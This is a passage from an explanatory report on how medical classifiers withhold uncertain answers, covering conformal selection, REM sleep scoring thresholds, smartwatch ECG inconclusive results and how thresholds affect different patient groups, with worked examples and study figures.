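Conformal methods also use labeled calibration cases, but most limit an average error rate instead of giving a bound that holds with a stated probability. They work with any model, even one whose confidence scores are poorly calibrated, but they require new patients and calibration patients to be distributed as if they had come from the same pool in random order.

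The standard method gives each case a set of possible answers. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, a study of narrowing in the spinal canal, describes the calculation. For each calibration case, researchers subtract the probability the model gave to the correct answer from 1. With 99 calibration cases, they take the 90th-smallest result as the cut-off so that sets include the correct answer 90% of the time. If the cut-off is 0.75, the set for a new case includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.25. Of the two sleep epochs used earlier to illustrate softmax, the clear one would get the set {N2} and the ambiguous one {N1, N2}.

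If a clinic accepts only the cases with a single answer, fewer than 90% of those answers may be right, because the 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose 600 of 1,000 epochs have one stage in their set and 400 have several. If the single-stage sets contain the expert's stage 504 times and the larger sets 396 times, the total is 900, or 90%, but only 84% of the automatically accepted answers (504 of 600) are right.

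Conformal selection limits errors among the accepted cases directly. A simple version with a 10% limit works as follows:

1. An expert labels 99 calibration recordings, and the clinic notes the model's confidence in each wrong answer.
2. For each new recording, the clinic counts the wrong calibration answers with at least as much confidence, adds 1 and divides by 100. The result is a p-value, which is small if the model rarely makes mistakes with that much confidence.
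3. The clinic sorts the m new recordings by p-value and compares the k-th smallest with 0.10 × k/m.
4. It finds the last recording whose p-value is within its limit and accepts that one and all those before it.

The table shows an invented batch of five recordings.

| Confidence | Wrong calibration answers at least as confident | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
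| 0.97 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0.93 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.08 | No |
| 0.70 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.10 | No |

The share of wrong answers among accepted cases would average at most 10% over many repetitions with new calibration sets and new batches, counting a batch with no accepted cases as 0%. In this batch, one wrong answer among the three accepted cases would be 33%. Unlike a fixed threshold, the cut-off depends on which other patients are in the batch.

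Conformal risk control can instead limit the chance that an arriving patient receives a wrong automatic answer. For each threshold, the clinic counts the calibration patients who would receive a wrong automatic answer, adds 1, and divides by the total number of calibration patients plus 1. It chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the result within the limit. With 199 calibration patients and a 5% limit, it can allow nine wrong answers, because (9 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 5%. This guarantee covers all arriving patients, including those who receive no automatic answer. If the model answers for only half of them, up to 10% of its answers could be wrong.

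Adding 1 to both the number of errors and the number of cases gives much weaker evidence of a low error rate than an exact bound does. With no serious errors in 65 severe retinopathy cases, the add-one estimate is 1/66, or 1.5%, while the exact bound for a single test is 4.5%. Li and Yu therefore report results that pass only the add-one check as descriptive and don't certify them.

Neither kind of guarantee gives the risk for one patient. Suppose a model answers 100 cases, of which 90 have a 1% chance of error and ten have a 41% chance. The expected number of errors is 0.9 + 4.1 = 5, so the group meets a 5% limit. A patient among the ten still faces a 41% risk, and the clinic may not know who those patients are. (Some conformal methods set separate limits for groups that the clinic can identify.)

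### StratCP: patients to act on and patients to defer

Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, which uses conformal selection to decide when a clinician can act on a model's answer. StratCP selects patients so that the expected share of wrong answers among them stays within a limit, such as 5%, and it can do this separately for each diagnosis. The lab tested it on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks.

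StratCP then gives each deferred patient a set of possible diagnoses. These patients are harder to diagnose than average, so sets calibrated on everyone would leave out the correct diagnosis too often. StratCP therefore applies its selection rule to the calibration patients as well and calibrates the sets only on those it would have deferred. Among deferred patients, the sets should contain the correct diagnosis 95% of the time on average. An optional step favors sets of related diagnoses that lead to similar care.

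| Task | Measure | StratCP | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing 39 eye conditions | Error among selected patients | 4.8% | 4.0% (standard conformal) |
| Detecting an IDH mutation in brain tumors | Error among patients called positive | 4.6% | 9.6% (standard conformal) |
| Predicting survival of at least 18 months with a brain tumor | Correct among patients selected as survivors | 95.4% | 77.7% (model's top answer) |

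In the IDH task, the standard method made nearly twice as many errors as the limit allowed, because it doesn't control errors among the selected patients. In the eye task, both methods stayed within the limit, but StratCP selected an average of 119.2 patients, compared with 97.5 for the standard method. Those figures imply about 5.7 errors for StratCP and 3.9 for the standard method, so roughly 8% of the additional answers were wrong. A clinic that uses its full error allowance will usually accept the model's answers for some patients whose individual risk of error is above the limit.

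In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate that diagnosing glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, from a stained tissue slide alone could save about 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 per case. This saving is a projection, as they list prospective trials as future work. A version of the method for hospital records, *Act or Defer: Error-Controlled Decision Policies for EHR Foundation Models*, gave the largest gains for rarer and more serious outcomes.

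Zitnik Lab says that calibration data must come from the place where clinicians will use the system. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, conformal sets meant to include the correct subtype 95% of the time did so only about 85% of the time in a different group of patients.

### When cases are not independent

The binomial bounds treat every case as independent, but a model that correctly diagnoses one patient with a disease will often be right about others with the same disease. Jiang and colleagues measured this in patients with 207 ultra-rare diagnoses. The correlation between answers for patients with the same diagnosis was 0.553. An approximate formula shows how much information this costs:

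effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of cases, m is the average number per diagnosis and ρ is the correlation. The study had roughly 940 ultra-rare cases, or about 4.5 per diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues calculated that these carried as much information as 322 independent cases, or 268 using a different estimate of the correlation.

The researchers also calculated how many cases they would need to certify their own system, which compares a patient's findings with profiles of known diseases. Among the 10% of ultra-rare cases with the highest confidence, its first suggestion was right 81% of the time. Certifying an error rate of at most 20% would take about 2,660 answered cases, because the observed error rate of 19% is so close to the limit. Since the system would answer only one case in ten, that means about 26,600 patients. A 30% limit would take about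 50 answered cases. The 81% is itself uncertain, because many patient records and disease profiles came from the same publications. When the researchers removed every finding in a disease's profile that the patient's own publication supported, accuracy among the most confident 10% fell to 12.3%.

The researchers then tested a certification method that allowed for clustering and should have exceeded its error limit in at most 10% of trials. It exceeded the limit in 11% to 44% of trials, depending on the setting, when the test diseases were absent from the calibration data, and in 13% to 23% when they divided cases at random, so that the same disease could appear in both the calibration and test data. The ranges overlap, so unseen diseases didn't always make the result worse, but the highest failure rates occurred when the test diseases were unseen. A clinic will regularly see patients with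 diseases that are missing from its calibration data.

Sleep epochs have the same problem, with patients in place of diagnoses. A weak electrode or unusual brain waves can cause errors throughout a night, so 1,000 epochs from one person are not 1,000 independent tests. Suppose a clinic has one night from each of ten patients, with 1,000 epochs per night, and errors within a night have a correlation of 0.05. The formula gives 10,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 196 independent epochs. Longer recordings would barely help, because the total could not exceed 10 / 0.05 = 200 however many epochs each night contained.

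A binomial bound calculated from all 10,000 epochs would therefore be far too optimistic. The same caution applies to the seizure detector that Seoni and colleagues tested on only two patients. A clinic should put all of a patient's epochs in the same set, either the one used to choose the threshold or the one used to test it, and estimate uncertainty by resampling whole patients. Even whole nights may not be fully independent if one technician scored them all, because that person's habits affect which answers count as errors.

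## What thresholds have achieved on sleep recordings and ECGs

To diagnose REM sleep behavior disorder, a physician measures muscle activity during REM sleep, when the muscles are normally slack. Epochs wrongly labeled REM distort that measurement. Strøm and colleagues therefore tested a threshold on REM alone, using U-Sleep on the research nights they had used to relate confidence to κ.

### Keeping only the surest REM sleep

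If REM was more likely than the other four stages combined but its probability was below the threshold, the rule left the epoch unclassified. Precision, the share of the model's REM epochs that the expert also scored as REM, rose from 85.3% to 95.6% at a threshold of 0.8 and to 98% at 0.9.

Guidelines recommend at least five minutes of REM, or ten epochs, for measuring muscle activity. At the 0.8 threshold, 323 people still had that much and 13 did not. For those 13, a technician would have to score REM by hand, or the clinic would have to accept epochs in which the model was less confident.

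The study also reports recall, which is normally the share of the expert's REM epochs that the model finds. Recall fell slightly, from 0.89 at the 0.8 threshold to 0.86 at 0.9. These figures may understate the loss, because the researchers left unclassified epochs out of their tables of right and wrong answers. A true REM epoch that the threshold withheld therefore seems to be excluded from recall instead of counted as missed.

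The reconstruction below shows how much this could matter. It starts with 1,000 epochs that the expert scored as REM and assumes the model finds 900 of them without a threshold. This assumption fits the average amounts of REM in the study. The other counts follow from the reported precision and recall.

| | No threshold | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True REM epochs kept | 900 | 810 | 615 |
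| False REM epochs kept | 155 | 37 | 13 |
| True REM epochs labeled as another stage | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Precision | 85% | 96% | 98% |
| Recall, leaving out withheld epochs | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Recall, counting withheld epochs as missed | 90% | 81% | 62% |

If the reported recall did count withheld epochs as missed, the 0.8 threshold would have removed about 114 false REM epochs and only ten true ones, which is hard to believe. The lower figures in the last row are more plausible, and they are acceptable for this purpose. People in the study averaged about an hour of REM, so most could lose a third of it and still have far more than five minutes. But a clinic should not use the remaining epochs to report a patient's total REM, because the figure would be too low.

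The model that had not trained on these patients gained less from the same threshold. Its precision rose by 9.4 points, from 82.2% to 91.6%, and 302 people kept five minutes of REM. The two models differ more in how far the threshold reduced their errors. It cut the share of REM calls that were false by about 70% for the fine-tuned model (from 14.7% to 4.4%) and by about 53% for the other (from 17.8% to 8.4%). Fine-tuning thus improved both the model's answers and the usefulness of its confidence in REM.

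Strøm and colleagues describe similar patterns in people with Parkinson's disease, people with isolated REM sleep behavior disorder and controls. They also saw similar differences between the two models in the Danish clinic's recordings, which is encouraging because κ was much lower there, at 0.64 on average.

The researchers call the 0.8 cut-off arbitrary. They didn't search for the value that gave the best result, so the gain in precision is less likely to be due to luck. But they give no reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.7 or 0.85, and a clinic would have to weigh for itself the gain in precision against the number of patients excluded.

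The study also does not show that the threshold improves diagnosis. The REM epochs it withholds may differ from those it keeps. Strøm and colleagues note that movement during REM can lead a program to mistake REM for wake, and that confidence is lower in epochs with arousals. A threshold might therefore remove some epochs in which patients act out their dreams, and muscle activity in the remaining ones would look too normal. Some of this loss may be harmless, because guidelines already recommend excluding REM epochs with arousals. The researchers say someone still has to compare the automatically selected epochs with REM selected by hand to see whether the measured muscle activity changes.

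### Sending doubtful epochs to a reviewer

Where gaps in the scoring would be a problem, a clinic can have a person score the doubtful epochs. An early version of this arrangement appears in Patanaik, Ong and colleagues (2018), in *An end-to-end framework for real-time automatic sleep stage classification*. Their software scored a night in about five seconds, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for a person, and gave each epoch a confidence from 0 to 10:

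confidence = (largest probability / second-largest probability) − 1, up to a maximum of 10

At a threshold of 1, the system flags every epoch whose most likely stage is less than twice as probable as the second most likely. The ambiguous epoch used earlier to illustrate softmax would score 0.382 / 0.283 − 1 = 0.35, so the system would flag it for a technician. The clear epoch would score 10, the maximum.

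This threshold flagged 12% of epochs, or about 120 on a typical night, in each of two groups that the model had not trained on: 210 patients at a sleep clinic in Singapore and 77 people with Parkinson's disease in San Diego. Patanaik and colleagues describe agreement on the unflagged epochs as "perfect" for the clinic patients and "substantial" for those with Parkinson's disease. Both words come from a conventional scale for κ, on which the top label begins just above 0.8, so "perfect" agreement can still include errors.

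The confidence score flagged 12% of epochs in both groups, although the model's accuracy was 81.4% on the clinic patients and only 72.1% on the people with Parkinson's disease. Even if every flagged epoch had been wrong, at least 18% of the unflagged ones in the Parkinson's group would still have been errors, against 7.5% in the clinic group, so reviewing 12% was too little for the harder recordings.

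Bechny and colleagues worked out how much review it takes to reach a chosen level of agreement. They held out 4,361 of the 8,832 clinical nights in their Bern database for testing. They ranked epochs with the second network that predicts U-Sleep's errors, which identified disputed epochs with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. They then raised a confidence threshold step by step, replacing the model's stage with the physician's in every epoch that fell below it.

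| Test recordings | κ without review | Epochs to review for κ of 0.80 | For 0.85 | For 0.90 | For 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 423, scored by many physicians | 0.75 | 7.6% | 15.7% | 25.6% | 41.5% |
| 1,966, scored by one outside physician | 0.78 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 18.8% | 32.9% |
| 1,972, scored by another | 0.73 | 8.3% | 17.3% | 29.0% | 44.0% |

Reaching a κ of 0.90 required reviewing at most 29% of epochs. Random review would have required roughly 55% to 63%, because review has to remove that share of the errors, so the confidence score cut the number of epochs to review by more than half. Further improvements required increasingly more review. Raising κ from 0.80 to 0.85 took another 7 to 9% of epochs, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 took another 14 to 16%. To find 90% of all the disputed epochs, a physician would have to review nearly half of the night's epochs.

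These percentages measure epochs, not working time. A scorer often has to look at neighboring epochs to stage one correctly, so reviewing a quarter of a night's epochs may take more than a quarter of the time needed to score the whole night.

The calculation also assumes a perfect reviewer. No physician reviewed any epochs in this test. The program inserted the original physician's label, which also served as the correct answer, so every reviewed epoch was correct by definition.

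The gain from review depends heavily on how often the reviewer agrees with the original label. In the first row of the table, the model gets 825 of every 1,000 epochs right. The 256 epochs with the lowest confidence include about 105 of its errors and 151 of its correct answers. If the reviewer restores the original label every time, accuracy rises to 93% and κ to 0.90. If a different physician reviews the same epochs and agrees with the original label on 70% of them, which may be optimistic for epochs chosen because they are doubtful, accuracy rises only to about 85% and κ to 0.79. At 59% agreement, the review would bring no gain.

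Bechny and colleagues partly answer this objection. The review is meant to make the night's scoring match the judgment of the physician responsible for it. The simulation fits that situation fairly well if the physician would give the same epoch the same stage on another day, but it fits badly if a clinic wants scoring that other experts would also accept.

### Smartwatch ECGs

Millions of people already use a medical classifier that can give no answer. Several smartwatches record a 30-second ECG when the wearer touches the watch with the other hand, and the software reports a normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or no clear result. Manufacturers set the rules for when the result is unclear and mostly keep them secret.

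*Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* (Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 studies and found that 15% of ECGs were inconclusive, or 17% without one outlying study. The share was 20% for the Apple Watch, 16% for the Withings ScanWatch and 14% for other brands. People reading the same kind of ECG found only 3 to 5% difficult or impossible to interpret, so most of the inconclusive ECGs contained enough information for a diagnosis.

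Some smartwatch ECGs get no answer because of a fixed limit on heart rate. According to Iqhrammullah and colleagues, the three best-known watches don't classify rhythms below 50 beats per minute. The upper limit is 150 for the Apple Watch, 120 for the Samsung Galaxy Watch and 100 for the ScanWatch. An ECG outside these limits gets no answer however clear it is, so this part of the system doesn't depend on confidence.

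Heart rate can't be the main reason on every watch, because the Apple Watch has the widest limits and the most inconclusive results. Weidlich, Mannhart and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings*, looked at what was unusual about the withheld ECGs. Of 28 from an Apple Watch, 17 contained noise or other artifacts, 12 had extra heartbeats, and only three had a very slow or fast rate. Of 33 from a Fitbit, 18 had a slow or fast rate and only eight had artifacts. (An ECG could have more than one of these features.)

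"Inconclusive" can therefore mean that the signal was bad, that the heart rate was outside the permitted range, or that the software could not decide. The wearer should respond differently in each case. Sitting still and recording again may help with a noisy signal, but it won't help someone whose heart is racing because of atrial fibrillation.

### Withheld ECGs and missed atrial fibrillation

A watch's accuracy depends heavily on whether inconclusive results count. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch* (Campo, Elie and colleagues, 2022) tested the ScanWatch on 262 heart patients in Paris. The lead author and several others worked for Withings, which makes the watch. Cardiologists determined each patient's rhythm from a standard 12-lead ECG recorded at the same time.

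| Watch's answer | 100 patients with atrial fibrillation | 113 patients with normal rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 77 | 0 |
| Normal rhythm | 3 | 109 |
| "Other" | 7 | 3 |
| "Noise" | 13 | 1 |

The watch detected atrial fibrillation in 77 of the 100 patients who had it, a sensitivity of 0.770. If the 20 patients whose result was "other" or "noise" are excluded, the same results give a sensitivity of 0.963 (77 of 80).

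The gap is large because the watch gave no answer for 20% of the patients with atrial fibrillation but for under 4% of those with a normal rhythm. Inconclusive results were also more common in people over 65 and in people already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. Human review would recover some of the missing cases. Cardiologists who read the watch's ECGs without seeing the 12-lead ECGs identified 89 of the 100 and found nine unreadable.

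Leaving out "other" rhythms also hides false alarms. The study's reported specificity of 1.000 means that the watch raised no false alarms among patients with a normal rhythm. Another 45 patients had a different rhythm disorder, and the watch classified 11 of them as having atrial fibrillation.

Two reviews describe the same effect on other watches. *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches* reports results for the Apple Watch in 734 patients, and *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* (Abdelrazik, Eldesouky and colleagues, 2025) for a Samsung watch in 200.

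| Watch | Sensitivity, withheld dropped | Sensitivity, withheld counted as errors | Specificity, withheld dropped | Specificity, withheld counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withings | 96% | 77% | 100% | 96% |
| Apple | 88% | 69% | 98% | 81% |
| Samsung | 94% | 88% | 94% | 81% |

The Samsung watch withheld answers from 7 of 100 patients with atrial fibrillation and 13 of 100 with a normal rhythm, whereas the ScanWatch withheld them more often from patients with atrial fibrillation. Whether the withheld cases are the sicker ones therefore depends on the device and on the people wearing it.

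When wearers are at high risk, ECGs that a smartwatch does not classify can show atrial fibrillation. In a recent trial, *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues (2026) gave Apple Watches to people having a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. Specialists reviewed the first 1,093 ECGs that these patients sent in. The watch had left 342 (31%) without a rhythm. Of the 119 that it had labeled only as "high heart rate", 68 (57%) showed atrial fibrillation and seven showed another fast rhythm.

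When the watch named a rhythm, it was right about 95% of the time. But the specialists found atrial fibrillation in 52% of the unclassified ECGs. The reported figures imply that, of the ECGs with atrial fibrillation, the watch labeled about 456 correctly, left about 178 unclassified and called at most 14 normal. Its sensitivity would be about 97% if the unclassified ECGs were excluded and about 70% if those with atrial fibrillation were counted as missed, a gap similar to the one in Paris.

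These percentages don't apply to everyone who gets a "high heart rate" result, because all the patients had a history of atrial fibrillation and chose which ECGs to send. They were more likely to send one that the watch had labeled as atrial fibrillation, high heart rate or inconclusive than one it had labeled normal. In a healthy 30-year-old, a fast heart rate is much more likely to come from exercise or anxiety. For patients like those in the trial, though, an unclassified ECG is a reason to look further. Most seem to have understood this, since they recorded another ECG the same day after 89% of unclassified results.

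### Answering more often

If people can read nearly all of the withheld ECGs, better software should be able to read more of them too. Weidlich and colleagues tested a neural network from PulseAI, a Belfast company with staff among the paper's authors. They recorded ECGs on four devices from 206 hospital patients, 60 of whom had atrial fibrillation. The manufacturers' software left 133 of the 824 ECGs (16%) inconclusive, while PulseAI's network left ten (1.2%).

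| Device | Sensitivity, manufacturer | Sensitivity, PulseAI | Specificity, manufacturer | Specificity, PulseAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliveCor KardiaMobile | 81% | 88% | 77% | 97% |
| Apple Watch 6 | 81% | 86% | 83% | 95% |
| Fitbit Sense | 67% | 91% | 82% | 94% |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch3 | 82% | 86% | 80% | 94% |

Specificity improved clearly on every device. Sensitivity was higher on all four, but only the Fitbit's gain was statistically significant. At first sight, the new network gives a result for more recordings and is more accurate.

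However, the researchers counted every inconclusive ECG as an error. Under this rule, a program that withholds 16% of its answers has an error rate of at least 16%, while a program that guesses on those cases gets credit for each correct guess. The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how many of the answers given were wrong.

| | Manufacturers' software | PulseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | about 657 | about 765 |
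| Wrong answers | about 34 | about 49 |
| Withheld | 133 | 10 |
| Coverage | 84% | 99% |
| Selective accuracy | about 95% | about 94% |

By this estimate, the network's answers were about as accurate as the manufacturers', and it gave far more of them. That is an achievement, because the additional ECGs were presumably harder than average, but it is not the one the sensitivity and specificity figures suggest. The network also gave roughly 15 more wrong answers.

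Which system is better depends on who reads the withheld ECGs. Cardiologists who read all 824 had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 97%. If they did as well on the 133 that the manufacturers' software withheld, they would make about four mistakes, bringing the total, including the software's, to about 38. With PulseAI, they would have only ten ECGs to read, 123 fewer, but the total would be about 49 mistakes, or about 11 more. A hospital with few cardiologists might accept that. For a wearer with no access to a cardiologist, an inconclusive result may be worth very little, and PulseAI is the better choice.

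### How a study should count withheld results

Reporting rules for diagnostic tests address this problem. The 2015 version of STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, includes an item on how researchers handled indeterminate results. In 2007 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further and advised test makers not to discard equivocal results when calculating accuracy.

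Published summaries don't always follow this advice. In *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues (2025) combined 26 studies and found a sensitivity of 95%. They count a case as missed only when the watch reported a normal rhythm in a patient with atrial fibrillation, so an inconclusive result in such a patient fits none of their four categories. For the Paris study, they use the sensitivity of 96%. In the same year, Iqhrammullah and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of only 86% for the watches' own readings. The treatment of inconclusive results probably explains part of the difference, although Barrera and colleagues also included watches that detect the pulse with light instead of recording an ECG.

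Counting every withheld result as an error avoids overstating the watch's accuracy, but it treats a withheld ECG from a sick patient as a missed case and one from a healthy patient as a false alarm. No one could use the watch that way, because wearers don't know whether they are sick. The consequences of a withheld result depend on what the wearer does next, as the Paris figures show.

| Response to a withheld ECG | Sensitivity | Specificity |
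|---|---|---|
| Left out of the count | 96% | 100% |
| Counted as an error for everyone | 77% | 96% |
| Everyone goes for a standard ECG | 97% | 96% |
| Everyone ignores it | 77% | 100% |

The third row counts a withheld result as an alarm, so the 20 patients with atrial fibrillation whose results were withheld would go on to get a diagnosis. The 113 people with a normal rhythm would make four unnecessary visits. In the fourth row, the same 20 patients go home untreated. The entire difference between 97% and 77% comes from how withheld results are handled.

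A study can't know how every clinic or wearer will respond to a withheld result, so it is safest to publish the full counts, with a separate row for withheld results that is split into patients with and without the disease. Readers can then calculate the figure that fits their situation. Campo and colleagues published these counts, so readers can check their headline figure. For the REM threshold, the corresponding number would be how many of the epochs the expert scored as REM were withheld at 0.8 and at 0.9.

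## Whether a threshold serves all patient groups equally

The ScanWatch applied the same rules to everyone, yet it withheld answers far more often from the Paris patients with atrial fibrillation than from those with a normal rhythm. A shared confidence threshold can also make coverage unequal, and it can leave one group with more errors among the answers it receives. Both problems occur in the invented example below, in which a clinic applies one threshold to two groups of 100 patients.

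| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without a threshold | 90 of 100 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Coverage | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Right among answers kept | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 98 of 120 (82%) |
| Right among answers withheld | 12 of 20 (60%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |

With the threshold, overall accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, but accuracy in group B falls from 60% to 50%. The clinic also refers 60 patients from group B and only 20 from group A. Referred patients may wait longer, but a person looks at their cases. Nobody checks the 20 wrong answers that group B receives automatically.

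The last row shows the reason for the fall. In group B, the model was right more often on the cases it withheld than on those it kept, so its more confident predictions were wrong more often.

### Confident errors in one group

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explain such results in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* by plotting each group's margins. A margin is the model's confidence, made positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. For models with two possible answers, they measure confidence as ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives its chosen answer. This is 0 at p = 0.5. An answer with probability 0.88 has a margin of about 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

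A threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. Only the two ends of the distribution remain:

selective accuracy = share with margin ≥ τ / (share with margin ≥ τ + share with margin ≤ −τ)

Accuracy rises if the threshold removes a larger fraction of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The table applies the formula to three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

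| Average margin | Accuracy without a threshold | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Coverage at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if it is at least 50% at full coverage and lowers it if it is below 50%. A model with high average accuracy can easily be below 50% on one small group.

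Group B's accuracy started at 60%, so it would have risen if the distribution were symmetric. Because it fell instead, the distribution must be lopsided, with too many confident errors.

Even when a threshold helps every group, it may help the weakest one least. Jones and colleagues compare the model with a reference that keeps the same total number of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the two-group example, the reference keeps 98 of the 150 right answers and 22 of the 50 wrong ones. Group B would keep about 39 right and 18 wrong, giving it 69% accuracy instead of the 50% it has with the threshold. In the bell-curve table, if the first two groups are of equal size, the second reaches 68% with the threshold but would reach 77% under the reference. The researchers prove that the weaker group is never more accurate with the threshold than under the reference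 if its margins have the same bell-like shape as the other group's but are shifted lower.

### Chest X-rays and four other datasets

The researchers tested this on five datasets in which a misleading clue often accompanies the correct answer. The only medical dataset has 156,848 chest X-rays, which the model checks for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Doctors commonly treat effusion with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then miss the effusion in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

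Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as coverage fell, but accuracy in the worst group followed three patterns:

- In photographs of faces, where the task was to name the hair color, it started below 50% and fell.
- In the X-rays, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose slowly. At 50% average coverage it had gone from 65% to 75%, while the second-worst group had gone from 77% to 95%.

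On the X-rays, the worst group did much worse than the reference at every threshold. Its margins were skewed toward confident errors, as group B's must be. Monte Carlo dropout, a more elaborate confidence score than the softmax maximum, gave similar results and so did not solve the problem.

Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which earlier researchers had already found that models relied on misleading clues. The results therefore show that a threshold can harm a group, but not how often this happens in clinical use.

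### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, looked for a similar problem in patients with less common conditions. They used public records of intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with 7,841 training cases. A model estimated each patient's risk of having each of 25 conditions, including stroke, pneumonia and shock. Their main model, MedFuse, combines measurements from the hospital record with a chest X-ray. They withheld the cases whose predictions had the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

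In this study, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher predicted risk than one without it, whereas the AUROC used so far in this report measured error detection. The study recalculated AUROC for the accepted patients at many thresholds and summarized the resulting curve by its area, the selective AUROC.

| Model | AUROC, all patients | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|
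| X-ray only | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| Hospital record only | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| MeTra (both sources) | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| DrFuse (both sources) | 0.726 | 0.677 |
| MedFuse (both sources) | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| MedFuse, reweighted | 0.742 | 0.764 |

For all five standard models, AUROC was lower when the model withheld uncertain cases (selective AUROC), although Lechuga López and colleagues had expected it to be higher. They attribute this to poor calibration that is hidden by averaging over all patients. MedFuse's calibration error averaged about 2% over all patients, but 49% among patients who had the condition. In all three models that use both sources, conditions with a larger error in this group tended to have a lower selective AUROC.

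Reweighting makes patients with uncommon conditions count more during training. It raised the average selective AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764, but the gains varied widely between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. It also raised calibration error over all patients from 2.1% to 4.9%. Temperature scaling left the selective AUROC at 0.705, as expected with only two possible answers.

### Why a well-calibrated model can give the same figures

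A large calibration error among patients who have a condition doesn't prove that the model is poorly calibrated. Suppose 10% of patients have the condition and a model assigns every patient a 10% risk. It predicts "no" for everyone with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. Among patients who have the condition, the prediction is always wrong, so the calibration error is 90 percentage points. Among the others, it is always right, and the error is 10 percentage points.

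Selecting patients by their true diagnosis is no longer a test of calibration, because it uses information that nobody has when the model answers.

The figures for gastrointestinal bleeding, which affected 7.08% of training patients, are close to this extreme. A model that gave everyone a 7.08% risk would have an error of 92.9% among patients with bleeding and 7.1% among the rest. MedFuse's errors were 89.6% and 7.2%, while its error over all patients was only about 1%. The model evidently gave most patients with bleeding a low risk, similar to everyone else's. This is a serious weakness in recognizing the condition, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model was poorly calibrated.

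The drop in AUROC is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the following hypothetical example, a perfectly calibrated model answers "no" for all 1,000 patients because each patient's risk is below 50%.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Patients with the condition | Confidence in "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 0.60 |

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy | AUROC | Sick patients given an automatic "no" |
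|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.6% | 0.82 | 74 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 96.2% | 0.69 | 34 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 98.0% | 0.50 | 14 |

The threshold works as intended, raising accuracy and sending more of the sick patients to a clinician. AUROC falls because the threshold withholds the patients at 40% risk, who were easiest to tell apart from the rest. Once every accepted patient has the same risk, AUROC can only be 0.5. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) argues more generally that raising AUROC among accepted cases requires ranking cases by their contribution to AUROC, not by their chance of error.

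Results for individual conditions fit this explanation. For stroke, which affected 8% of patients, MedFuse's AUROC was 0.856 and its selective AUROC was 0.560. Selective AUROC was higher than AUROC for all seven conditions that affected more than 30% of patients, including heart failure (0.842 against 0.792). Lechuga López and colleagues note that AUROC collapses at extreme thresholds when nearly all accepted patients belong to one class. Rarity can cause both a large calibration error among the sick and a low selective AUROC, which may explain why the two occur together. It may not explain everything, because AUROC often levelled off or fell at moderate thresholds too.

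The study's warning about averages still holds despite this criticism. A clinic can learn almost nothing about patients with an uncommon condition from an overall calibration error of 2%, and a confident "no" to such a patient will pass any reasonable threshold. In the invented example, 14 sick patients still receive a confident "no" at a threshold of 0.95. Separating them from the 686 healthy patients with the same risk takes new information about each patient, and can't be done by changing the threshold or recalibrating the model. To test a threshold for an uncommon condition, a clinic should count the patients who have the condition and receive an automatic "no", a number that selective AUROC doesn't provide.

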